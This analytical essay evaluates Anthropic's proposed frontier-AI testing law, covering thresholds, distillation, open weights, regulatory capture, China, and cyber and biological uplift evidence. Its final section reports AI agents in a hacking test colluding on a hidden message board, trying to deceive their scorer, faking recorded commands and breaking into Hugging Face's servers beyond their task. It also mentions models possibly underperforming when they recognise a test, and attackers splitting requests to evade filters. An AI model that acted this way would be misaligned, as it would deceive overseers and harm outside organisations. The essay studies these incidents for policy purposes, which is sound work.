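A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful as training gets more efficient. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year and 5.6 × 10²⁴ the year after. It would then fall below the threshold while being no less dangerous. Governor Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as those the bill targeted, or more so.

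Anthropic accepts the point and wants an agency to review the criteria at least once a year, with input from industry, academia and civil society. It doesn't say whether the agency could change the numbers itself or would have to ask Congress. It also says that a threshold based on capabilities "may make sense" later. Such a threshold would correspond more closely to the danger, but a developer can only learn a model's capabilities by testing it. The law would therefore need a cheap screening test for many more models, and a full evaluation of those that did well.

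Distillation causes a related problem. The law and policy site Just Security explains that a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher", which gives the student much of the teacher's ability at a lower cost. The practice is often legitimate. Toner (2026) told senators that the major companies routinely distil their own best models into lighter ones, such as Google's Gemini Flash series.

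A student model with 30 billion parameters takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 10 trillion tokens, less than a fifth of the threshold. If Google makes it, Google must still discuss it in its risk report, because the June framework requires covered developers to report on every model they offer to outsiders. If a small company makes the same model from a competitor's outputs, nobody has to report on it. The framework counts the compute that a model "requires" but does not specify whether this includes the compute used for the teacher model.

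Training a model on another model's answers adds very little to its total FLOP, so a regulator who looked only at FLOP would not notice it. The Decoder reported that in February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each exchange yielded 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the training data in the earlier example.

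New York's legislators tried to deal with this in an earlier version of the RAISE Act, which had a separate tier for distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, but they later removed the tier. CSIS thinks it was a reaction to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and points out that naming distillation would not have helped if developers found some other way to make small models powerful.

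The June framework doesn't say whose compute counts when a company fine-tunes, or further trains, a model that someone else trained. Suppose a company downloads a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and uses another 10²⁴ to make it better at finding software vulnerabilities. If only its own training counts, the company falls well below a threshold of 10²⁵, even though the model took more than five times that much compute to train. California's SB 53 counts the original training run along with the developer's later modifications, so the company would be over the threshold. Adopting California's rule would be sensible, and the framework's financial thresholds would keep it from covering every hospital or university that adapts a large model.

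### Foreign developers and open weights

The definition in the June framework does not mention nationality, so a Chinese company that meets both conditions has the same duties as Anthropic. But fines and bans on deployment work against companies that have American customers, offices or assets. They have much less effect on a developer in Beijing that posts its weights online for anyone to download.

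Models whose developers do this are called open-weight models, and Kimi K3 made the argument over them urgent. It rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's products, and in late July the Trump administration and Congress were considering how to respond. *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) describes a letter in which technology leaders, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, urged Washington not to restrict open models. Harry Godfrey, head of a trade group for nearly 200 startups, said a ban would be "an existential threat to hundreds of companies" that build on them.

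Amodei replied in a blog post that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that he instead asked for tighter chip controls, a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", and mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Quartz (2026) adds that he wanted the tests to apply regardless of a model's origin, with an exemption for less capable models developed by startups and academics.

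In July, Amodei exempted startups whose models are less capable, whereas the June framework exempts any startup below its revenue and spending thresholds, however capable its model is. Kimi K3 may be exempt under the June version, since it is close to the frontier but its developer might earn and spend too little to be covered. If the tests are meant to catch dangerous models, July's version is better, because June's would exempt some of the models Amodei worries about most.

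According to The Decoder's summary, Amodei objects to open weights because they lack safeguards and nobody can recall them. The June framework would let the agency restrict access to a model already in use "in extreme cases", but that works only if a company controls access, so the only useful check on open weights is before release.

The test would also be harder for an open model to pass. Under the framework, passing depends on whether a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe as deployed, with its safeguards taken into account. A closed model that can help with a biological weapon may pass because its developer filters requests and closes suspicious accounts. An open model with the same ability would probably fail, because users can remove its refusals and run it without a filter. Although the rule would apply equally to open and closed models, it would work much like a ban on open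 models with dangerous abilities.

Amodei could answer that this reflects a real difference in risk. He has called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and he disputes the industry letter's claim that open weights necessarily make AI safer. His case is strongest for biology, where he argues that a capable model could help weaponise a virus quickly, while the defences would take years to build. The balance is less clear in cybersecurity, because defenders can use an open model to find and fix their own weaknesses. But even without an outright ban, Godfrey's members have reason to worry. Few of them would have to submit their own models for testing, but they could lose access to the strongest open models if those models failed a test.

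### Is it regulatory capture?

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has led to accusations of regulatory capture. Critics use the term both for the kind of capture that House staff saw at the FAA and for a company shaping rules so that they hurt its rivals more than itself.

The political communication scholar Dave Karpf makes both complaints in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He was responding to the September essay, which calls for slower development, but much of his argument applies to the June proposal too. He grants that Amodei believes what he writes, but objects that the proposals would all benefit Anthropic.

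Karpf starts with Anthropic's finances. The company was winning the AI race, had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf suggests that if Amodei were worried enough, he would have delayed the sale. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to a photo caption in *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l'IA* (Puel, 2026). Eleven days later, Amodei published another essay asking for stricter legislation. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the shares had slipped below their $83 offer price the week before and rose about 8% to $98.85 that morning.

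The financial interest is very large. The share price is poor evidence of anything more, because it can move for many reasons in a single morning. At most, it suggests that investors did not expect the proposed rules to harm Anthropic much. That would fit Karpf's view, but investors might also have believed that Congress won't pass the rules.

Karpf also claims that Amodei wants the government to require what Anthropic already does, and there is good evidence for this. The June framework would make system cards and regular risk reports compulsory, and Anthropic already publishes both. A rival starting from nothing would have to spend more to comply. However, any sensible safety rule will favour companies that were already careful, and that would be an odd reason to reject it. The claim would be more damaging if Anthropic had picked practices that are expensive for others and do little for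 safety, but Karpf gives no example of one.

Others argue that compliance costs will protect the leading companies from new competitors. The news site Forkast describes Amodei's July position as "high-barrier compliance that favors established incumbents", but does not estimate the cost. The usual reply is that small firms are exempt, which is true and refutes the claim for new startups.

It works less well for a growing company. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on it, while one that had just reached $500 million would spend 4%. The second company is the kind most likely to challenge Anthropic within a few years, and it would take on all the duties at once. Congress could soften this by phasing in the duties, starting with incident reports and security and adding the full outside evaluation later. A very capable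 model from a mid-sized company would then go longer without a full evaluation, so the phase-in would have to exclude models that show dangerous abilities.

Karpf's remaining complaint is that outside evaluators who work inside Anthropic, for a fraction of its salaries, will end up applying for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron, and argues that such monitoring works in banking only because the government requires it. This is a serious objection to voluntary evaluation, but it supports a binding law, which Amodei asked for in June. Karpf's claim that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself fits the September plan, which starts with a voluntary step, better than the June proposal for an agency that can seek fines and block releases.

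The other common reply to the charge is that Anthropic would be bound too. On its own this proves little, since a rule can bind everyone and still cost one company less. Three details of the proposal are more persuasive:

- **State law.** Established companies often want a single federal rule that displaces stricter state laws. Anthropic would allow that only for specific functions, and only if the federal regime were at least as strong as its own proposal.
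- **Liability.** Complying with the federal rules would not protect a developer from lawsuits under state law. Amodei repeated this in November, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.
- **Who gets blocked.** A power to stop dangerous models falls first on whoever makes the most capable ones. On 12 June, two days after Amodei's essay, the federal government used export controls to bar people who were not American citizens from two of Anthropic's own models, Mythos and Fable.

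Anthropic's behaviour in 2024 can be read either way. It asked California to weaken SB 1047, a bill that a company seeking a barrier against competitors might have welcomed. But a company might also resist rules while they are costly and support them once it has already paid to comply, which is roughly the pattern Karpf would predict.

On this evidence, Anthropic would probably gain some advantage over less prepared rivals, though nobody has shown that it designed the rules for that purpose. The advantage is a good reason for Congress to set the thresholds with advice from people who have no stake in any developer. It is a weak reason to leave models untested, because it has no bearing on whether a model can help someone make a weapon. Karpf does not oppose regulation, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could already do far more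 to hold the industry liable for harm. That approach would reduce Anthropic's influence over the rules, but it would hold companies liable only after the harm had occurred.

### Would testing help China?

If Washington can enforce its rules only against companies within its reach, the rules might slow American developers while Chinese ones continue. This objection gained force in September, when Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. Leavy (2026) states it bluntly in the title *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

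This objection is stronger against a slowdown than against testing. Suppose a developer releases a model every four months and each test takes one month. If the developer works on the next model during the test, every release comes a month late, but releases are still four months apart, so the delay doesn't grow. If training itself slows down, the developer falls further behind with each generation.

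Even so, a month matters. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei disclosed in November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He called this "very substantial in a race" in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If six weeks is substantial among American companies, a lengthy test could also use up a good part of a narrow lead over China.

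In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) agrees that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. His answer to the objection, in Mowshowitz's summary, is that America has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. He backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills on chip exports. His answer also includes protecting model weights, and he gave better security as one of the main reasons for the six-week delay. In July he had already asked for action against distillation, and the June framework would create channels for developers to report such attacks to the agency and warn each other.

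The argument for chip controls rests on a large gap in hardware. According to The Decoder, an Anthropic paper on competition with China cited an analysis that put Huawei's total computing capacity at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful" and attributes the strength of Chinese models to talent, loopholes in the controls and distillation. This explanation could fit almost any result, because Anthropic can credit the controls when Chinese models fall behind and blame the loopholes when they keep up. Anthropic also competes with those models. Kimi K3 shows that the hardware gap, which may well be real, hasn't kept Chinese developers far from the frontier.

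The writers at Lawfare doubt that denying China technology can achieve as much as its supporters hope. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths and leads in batteries, power generation and industrial robots, none of which American export controls can restrict. They also call it a fallacy that domestic regulation holds America back. Together, these points would let Amodei keep his case for testing without relying so heavily on export controls.

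The think tank CNAS (2026) warns that Chinese developers lock in gains from each new generation of American models they distil. If so, releasing a model quickly also helps China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slower American progress would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less to steal. Keeping a model off the market until it passes a test would have a similar but smaller effect, since outsiders can't train on the answers of a model they can't use. They could still steal its weights, so the benefit depends on the security duties.

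None of this helps with a dangerous model that a Chinese developer releases openly. The UK AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trail the frontier by a few months in cybersecurity, according to The Decoder. If an American test keeps a dangerous hacking ability off the market, attackers may therefore get something similar from an open model within months. The delay is still useful if software companies use it to fix the weaknesses the stronger model found. It is much less useful for biological weapons, where the defences take years.

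For those risks, American testing would eventually need a Chinese counterpart, but two of Amodei's aims conflict. In September he proposed coordinating with China on safety, and in the same essay he asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment. Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The two governments have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents after they happen, which Amodei welcomed, but neither has agreed to let the other see how it tests a model before release.

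## Cyberattacks and biological weapons

Amodei's first premise is that the risks of frontier AI are now definite enough to regulate. The evidence supports this better for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. Researchers have watched a model carry out most of a cyberattack, but the largest laboratory trial did not find that AI helped novices complete the work a biological weapon would require.

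### What counts as catastrophic

In the June framework, Anthropic defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a covered model, or the model's use or release, will materially contribute to significant death, injury or damage. The framework gives no figures but recommends following California's SB 53, which sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property losses above $1 billion. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the harm must arise from a single incident in which a model does one of several things. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists these as giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human intervention, and evading the control of its developer or user.

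These conditions could exclude serious cybercrime. Suppose a gang uses a model to break into 100 hospitals over several months, and each loses $20 million. The total is twice the threshold, but a court might count the attacks as 100 incidents rather than one. If the gang directs each attack itself, the clause on cyberattacks wouldn't apply at all. Anthropic's category, "offensive cyber operations", has no exception for attacks directed by a human. Congress should leave the exception out, because criminals directing a model are a large part of the danger.

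Anthropic chose its four risks because the harm would be severe, hard to reverse and plausible with AI systems in the near term. A short list also limits the agency's power. An official who could block a model for any kind of harm might block one for its political answers, which would be harder if the law required evidence about weapons or hacking. But the agency couldn't block a model over a danger outside the list, even with strong evidence. Chemical weapons, for example, are not among the four, although SB 53 covers them and Anthropic tests its own models for them. Anthropic expects the list to change, and rival plans already include other risks.

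Anthropic also uses "catastrophic risk" in two senses. In the system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview, it adopts a legal definition much like California's for regulatory purposes, but in its voluntary safety policy the term means the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence. Anthropic was applying that policy when it concluded that catastrophic risks from the model "remain low", so the conclusion doesn't show that the model is unlikely to contribute to an attack that kills 60 people. An evaluator under the proposed law would have to consider that risk.

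### What Mythos Preview can do

In a cyberattack, the attacker finds a weakness in software, writes an exploit (code that uses the weakness), gets into a network and moves through it to the systems worth damaging. Most break-ins harm only one organisation, but an attack could cause mass harm if it disabled something many people depend on, such as a power grid, or if one exploit worked on software that millions of computers run. A model adds to the danger if it does the work for people who lack the skill, or lets skilled attackers reach many more targets. Testers therefore measure how much of an attack a model can complete by itself and how much a non-expert can achieve with it.

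Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It gave access to selected companies and open-source developers under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model's ability to develop exploits was a primary reason for withholding it from the public.

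In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's own tests of the model. They gave it a program's source code in an isolated environment and asked it to find a vulnerability on its own. It found thousands of flaws that it rated high or critical in severity, one of them 27 years old. Security contractors checked 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89%. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

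The company's previous model, Opus 4.6, had found a set of flaws in part of the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed those flaws, so the exploits threatened only people who had not updated their browsers. But in a separate test, Mythos Preview took complete control of ten programs that had every available fix.

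The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the model independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles. No model could solve any of these puzzles before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network. A full attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

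With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But an attacker doesn't need a reliable model, because at a 30% success rate, five independent attempts have an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of succeeding at least once. In practice, a failed attempt might alert the victim, whereas AISI's network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once it had been given network access.

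In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the model completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second attack, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first attack in 3 of 10 attempts, matching the earlier version of Mythos Preview. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, and both new models exceeded that trend.

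Anthropic had an interest in making Mythos Preview look impressive, so Epoch AI gathered the public evidence. Epoch's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks and puts the model roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, mainly in developing exploits. Epoch is less sure that the model was a leap in finding flaws. In May, serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations were 262% above their 2025 level, but people were also searching much harder because Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of the model. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

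Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, came out in June. The Decoder reported that it scored 78% on a test of exploit development, compared with 69% for Mythos Preview and 40% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

### The same skill repairs software

A software maker has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and a working exploit proves that a reported flaw is real. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic compare Mythos Preview to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input to make it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as security experts had feared, but they also became a standard tool for securing important software. The researchers expect AI to favour defenders in the long run too, though attackers might benefit first if developers release models carelessly.

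Vulnerabilities take longer to fix than to find. When Anthropic published its findings, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. Even a published patch protects only those who install it, and attackers can study the patch to learn what was wrong. A hospital that installs updates once a month is safe if attackers need six weeks to turn a patch into an exploit, but it can be exposed for most of the month if a model does it overnight.

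The dangerous ability is therefore well established by Anthropic's tests and by a government institute. It is still an inference that this ability will lead to a catastrophe, because no test has shown a model defeating a well-defended network and causing damage on the scale described in SB 53. Sceptics discussed by Epoch AI point out that GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview on many tests and that its release caused no disaster. This is somewhat reassuring, but a short period without a disaster is weak evidence about rare events. Amodei's premise about cyberattacks holds well enough to justify testing, since a law passed only after the damage would come too late to prevent it.

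### Can a model teach someone to make a weapon?

After planning a biological attack, someone still has to get the materials, produce the agent in a laboratory and release it, and failure at any stage ends the attempt. Much of the skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and can't easily pick it up from a text. A model could make an attack more likely by guiding a novice through this work, or by giving a trained team rare expertise it lacks.

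Anthropic has a threshold for each case. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the second, CB-2, if it can significantly help groups such as a moderately funded team with expert support to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19, typically with a novel weapon.

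Researchers use "uplift" to mean the difference between what people can do with a model and what they can do with other tools. A model's exam results are a poor measure of uplift because answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that frontier models score about 52% on a demanding virology test on which experts average about 22%. A researcher at the evaluation group METR (2026) helped run a trial to find out how much that advantage helps novices.

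*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on the production of a virus. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, had the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with the filters for dangerous content switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%).

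This result is the best evidence that AI was not much help at the laboratory bench, but it is weaker than it sounds, because so few people finished that it is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. A trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Yet participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use.

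The effect was much larger on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for some of them. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outscored experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

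Smaller trials fit this pattern. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two laboratory studies, with eight and ten participants. One found no evidence of uplift, and the other found a trend in favour of AI but was too small to confirm it. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also concludes that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

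Even a large uplift wouldn't raise the risk of an attack in proportion, because few people want to carry one out and other obstacles remain. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. Their estimate is only a judgement, but a doubling would still matter a great deal.

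### Compared with what?

Measured uplift depends on which tools a model is compared with. Anthropic's baseline is what people could do with the tools available in 2023, when AI was much weaker. In November 2026, the developer Reflection instead compared its new model, Beam, with the Chinese model Kimi K3. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of how well each model helped a novice plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The results were not statistically significant.

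Reflection's method measures how much one more release adds to the danger. That is a reasonable question for a company, but as a legal standard the method would let the risk rise gradually. If each new model helps 1.2 times as much as the last, no single release looks alarming, but after five releases the help has grown by a factor of about 2.5. A regulator should therefore keep the baseline fixed, as Anthropic does, and report the comparison with current rivals separately.

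Anthropic's own findings on biology became less reassuring during 2026:

| | CB-1: help with known weapons | CB-2: help with damage far beyond COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Hard to be confident, but Anthropic applied the safeguards | Not passed |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Treated as passed | Not passed, but a "much less clear" judgement |
| Mythos 5.1 (later in 2026) | Passed | Not passed, "with some uncertainty" |

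Anthropic asked biology PhD graduates to construct catastrophic scenarios with Mythos Preview's help. Their plans all had critical shortcomings, whereas leading experts could consistently devise largely feasible ones. By June, Anthropic thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes CB-2 as functionally replacing the rare expert talent that limits the development of novel weapons.

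No published trial shows a current model enabling a novice to make a weapon, so the biological risk is inferred from models' success on computer tasks, their steady improvement and expert judgement. This inference is reasonable because trials take so long that their results will usually describe models that developers have already replaced. The models in the largest trial are now well over a year old. Amodei claims only that biological risks "may soon follow" the cyber risk. His premise is weaker for biological weapons than for cyberattacks, and the case for testing relies more on how bad an attack would be.

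### Does biology favour the attacker?

In a footnote to his essay, Amodei suggests that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and a catastrophe could be much worse.

Much of the difference is that defences against cyberattacks can spread faster. A software company can write one patch and send it to millions of machines the same day, and a victim with good backups can restore its systems. To protect people from a biological weapon, scientists have to develop and test a vaccine, factories have to produce it, and people have to take it. Meanwhile, as Anthropic notes in the June framework, a released agent copies itself, spreads from person to person and can evolve to evade existing treatments.

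Preparing a biological attack, however, is harder than preparing a cyberattack. A hacker can try again in seconds at almost no cost, while someone making a pathogen needs equipment, materials and weeks of skilled work, and may become infected. In the 2025 trial, about 94% of participants failed to finish even with a fully equipped laboratory, which suggests how large the obstacle is. Amodei's claim therefore holds once a working weapon exists, but the difficulty of making one still protects the public. A more capable model could erode that protection, which is a good reason to test models for this ability.

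### How safeguards change the verdict

Evaluators need to test a model both with and without its safeguards. Anthropic runs much of its biological testing on a version trained without the usual refusals, to see what the model can do. It then judges the risk with safeguards in place, including classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous content as it appears. For Mythos Preview, the company concluded that these measures made the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible".

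The same model can therefore pass with one set of safeguards and fail with another. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic released the model behind Mythos 5 to the public as Fable 5, with safeguards that send certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model. A small group of approved organisations that defend computer systems got Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted.

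Suppose 1,000 people a year try to make a biological weapon, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. That gives 0.01 attacks a year. If a model makes each of them five times as likely to succeed, the figure rises to 0.05. If safeguards stop 99% of them from getting the model's help, the figure is 0.0104. The safeguards have cut the increase from 400% to 4%. But if somebody publishes a reliable way around them, the figure returns to 0.05, even though the model hasn't changed.

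An evaluator who takes safeguards into account must therefore judge how long they will last and how fast the developer can repair them. The evaluator must also record what the model can do without them. Anthropic says that when its safeguards are adequate, it may analyse less thoroughly whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. This saves effort, but if the safeguards later fail, the company and the government will know less about what attackers have gained. A law should require the full capability test in every case.

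### What a test can miss

Testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do, so a poor score shows only that these testers, with this budget, did not get dangerous help. AISI limits how much text a model may process in its standard hacking tasks so that it can compare models over time, and says this understates their ability. On the simulated networks it allowed 40 times as much text, and performance was still improving at the limit, so an attacker with more money could go further. In biology, Zhang and colleagues found that novices got less out of the models than the models could produce alone, so people who learn to use them better may gain more than the trial suggests. A model may also recognise a test and do worse than it could. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* raises this as a possible explanation for a dip in Opus 4.6's results.

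Safeguards can also fail after release, as they did with Fable 5. In the computer-based study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in obtaining sensitive biological information from the 2025 models, even though safeguards were active.

The hardest problem for an evaluator may be an attacker who splits a dangerous project into harmless requests. A student might ask how to keep cells alive, or a programmer whether some code has a flaw. A filter that checks each message separately will let both through, and it should, because nearly everyone who asks has a good reason. An attacker can spread these questions over several accounts, or over models from different companies, so that no developer sees the whole project. Evaluators can catch some of this by giving testers a complete task and several models to use together, as Zhang and colleagues did. After release, developers would have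 to look for patterns across conversations and share what they find.

### Defences that work whichever model an attacker uses

The second part of the June framework would have governments make attacks harder to carry out and less damaging, regardless of where attackers get the ability to launch them. This would help against attacks that use open-weight models, models from foreign developers or stolen weights, none of which American testing can fully control.

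For biology, Anthropic would require companies that make synthetic DNA, or the machines that produce it, to screen orders for dangerous sequences and verify the customers who want them. An attacker who has assembled a plan from harmless-looking questions would still have to get past this check. The screening itself needs testing, since AI agents outperformed the median expert at evading it in a study cited in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. Anthropic also calls for systems that detect unfamiliar pathogens early, stockpiles of respirators for essential workers, and research on medicines that work against many viruses.

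To defend against cyberattacks, Anthropic wants binding schedules for installing patches in critical infrastructure, adjusted to what each sector can manage. If the hospital in the earlier example installed patches within two days instead of a month, it would eliminate most of the time it is exposed to a fast exploit. Anthropic also wants funding for the national cybersecurity agency and its partners to handle 10 to 100 times as many vulnerability reports as now, each in less than seven days. Engineers would help water utilities, school districts and small hospitals that can't afford their own security teams. The company also proposes legal protection for developers who share information about threats, which would make it easier to spot an attacker who uses several companies' models.

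Many of these measures would be worth having without AI, since they also protect against natural epidemics and ordinary criminals. But Anthropic acknowledges that the most important ones take years to build. Keeping a dangerous model off the market, or restricting it to defenders, gives people more time to build them, and that time is more useful against cyberattacks than against biological weapons. Anthropic has no comparable list of public defences against loss of control or automated research, and says that work on them is less mature.

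## Loss of control and automated AI research

The remaining two risks on Amodei's list can arise even when nobody intends harm. A model can escape its developers' control and do damage, and automated research can bring dangerous models sooner. Evidence on both grew quickly after the essay appeared. In July 2026, AI agents taking two separate hacking tests attacked real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. By November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

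### Error, misuse and loss of control

Suppose a model manages a company's computer network. Loss of control would mean that the model skips its security checks and deletes the logs that would reveal this, so well that the staff neither notice nor manage to stop it. If the model deletes the customer database because it misread an instruction, that is an ordinary error, which the staff can see and correct, while a deletion ordered by an intruder is misuse.

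Loss of control requires both a model that acts against its developers' intentions and developers who can't reliably catch or stop it. The first is a failure of alignment, which AISI (2026) defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. A developer that catches a misaligned model at once has a faulty product but has not lost control.

Evaluators also distinguish capability, what a model can do, from propensity, what it tends to do. A loss-of-control catastrophe requires both. To test for a capability, evaluators push the model as hard as they can, and a single success proves the model has it. Propensity is how often the model behaves a certain way, which varies with the situation, so evaluators have to guess which situations the model will face after release.

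### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, during a hacking test called ExploitGym. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a command line. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the attack from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

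Each agent in ExploitGym had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but agents stuck on impossible tasks discovered that they shared a store of downloadable software, and from 8 July they used it as a message board. Within hours they worked out how to generate the flags without doing the tasks. They wrongly assumed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way, so hundreds of them began looking for ways to deceive it. One agent handed out assignments, and others volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own task but give the group information.

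The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. On 10 July, an agent found working credentials for the company's site exposed on the internet. The next day, agents uploaded a malicious dataset, ran their own code on the company's servers and moved deeper into its systems, mainly to look for clues about the scorer. About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack, even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. At least 96 transcripts contain faked commands, in which the agent ran a different command from the one recorded. The fakes METR found were all small trials, but it could not rule out that it had missed better ones.

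The incident is strong evidence of what a group of agents can do. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a similarly capable agent working alone probably could not have, so testing agents individually would have understated the danger.

The evidence on propensity is harder to interpret. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and if that means at least 20,000, no more than 6% ever used the board. The agents in the first figure were surrounded by others that were already cheating, while most of those in the second never found the board, so neither figure measures how often the same models would attack someone during ordinary office work. METR's agreed scope also excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances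 and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators could not themselves run the main model, which OpenAI describes as an internal research prototype it never intended to release.

By the definition above, OpenAI lost control for a time, because it did not reliably detect or stop behaviour it did not want. The company has said that its agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and that they kept compromising the company's own infrastructure after 13 July. Nobody was hurt, however, and Amodei accepts that the economic damage was minimal.

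He nevertheless gave the incident as one of two reasons for wanting the industry to slow down. He worries that in 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast assumes that capability keeps rising while the agents remain as misaligned as they were in July. Developers are trying to reduce that misalignment, but they would need a good way to measure the agents' propensity to misbehave to know whether they had succeeded.

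### Fake accounts and a real maintainer

AISI's test in the same month gives a better measurement, because the institute ran one challenge many times. It asked several models to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. It deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards against hacking were off. AISI found that an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

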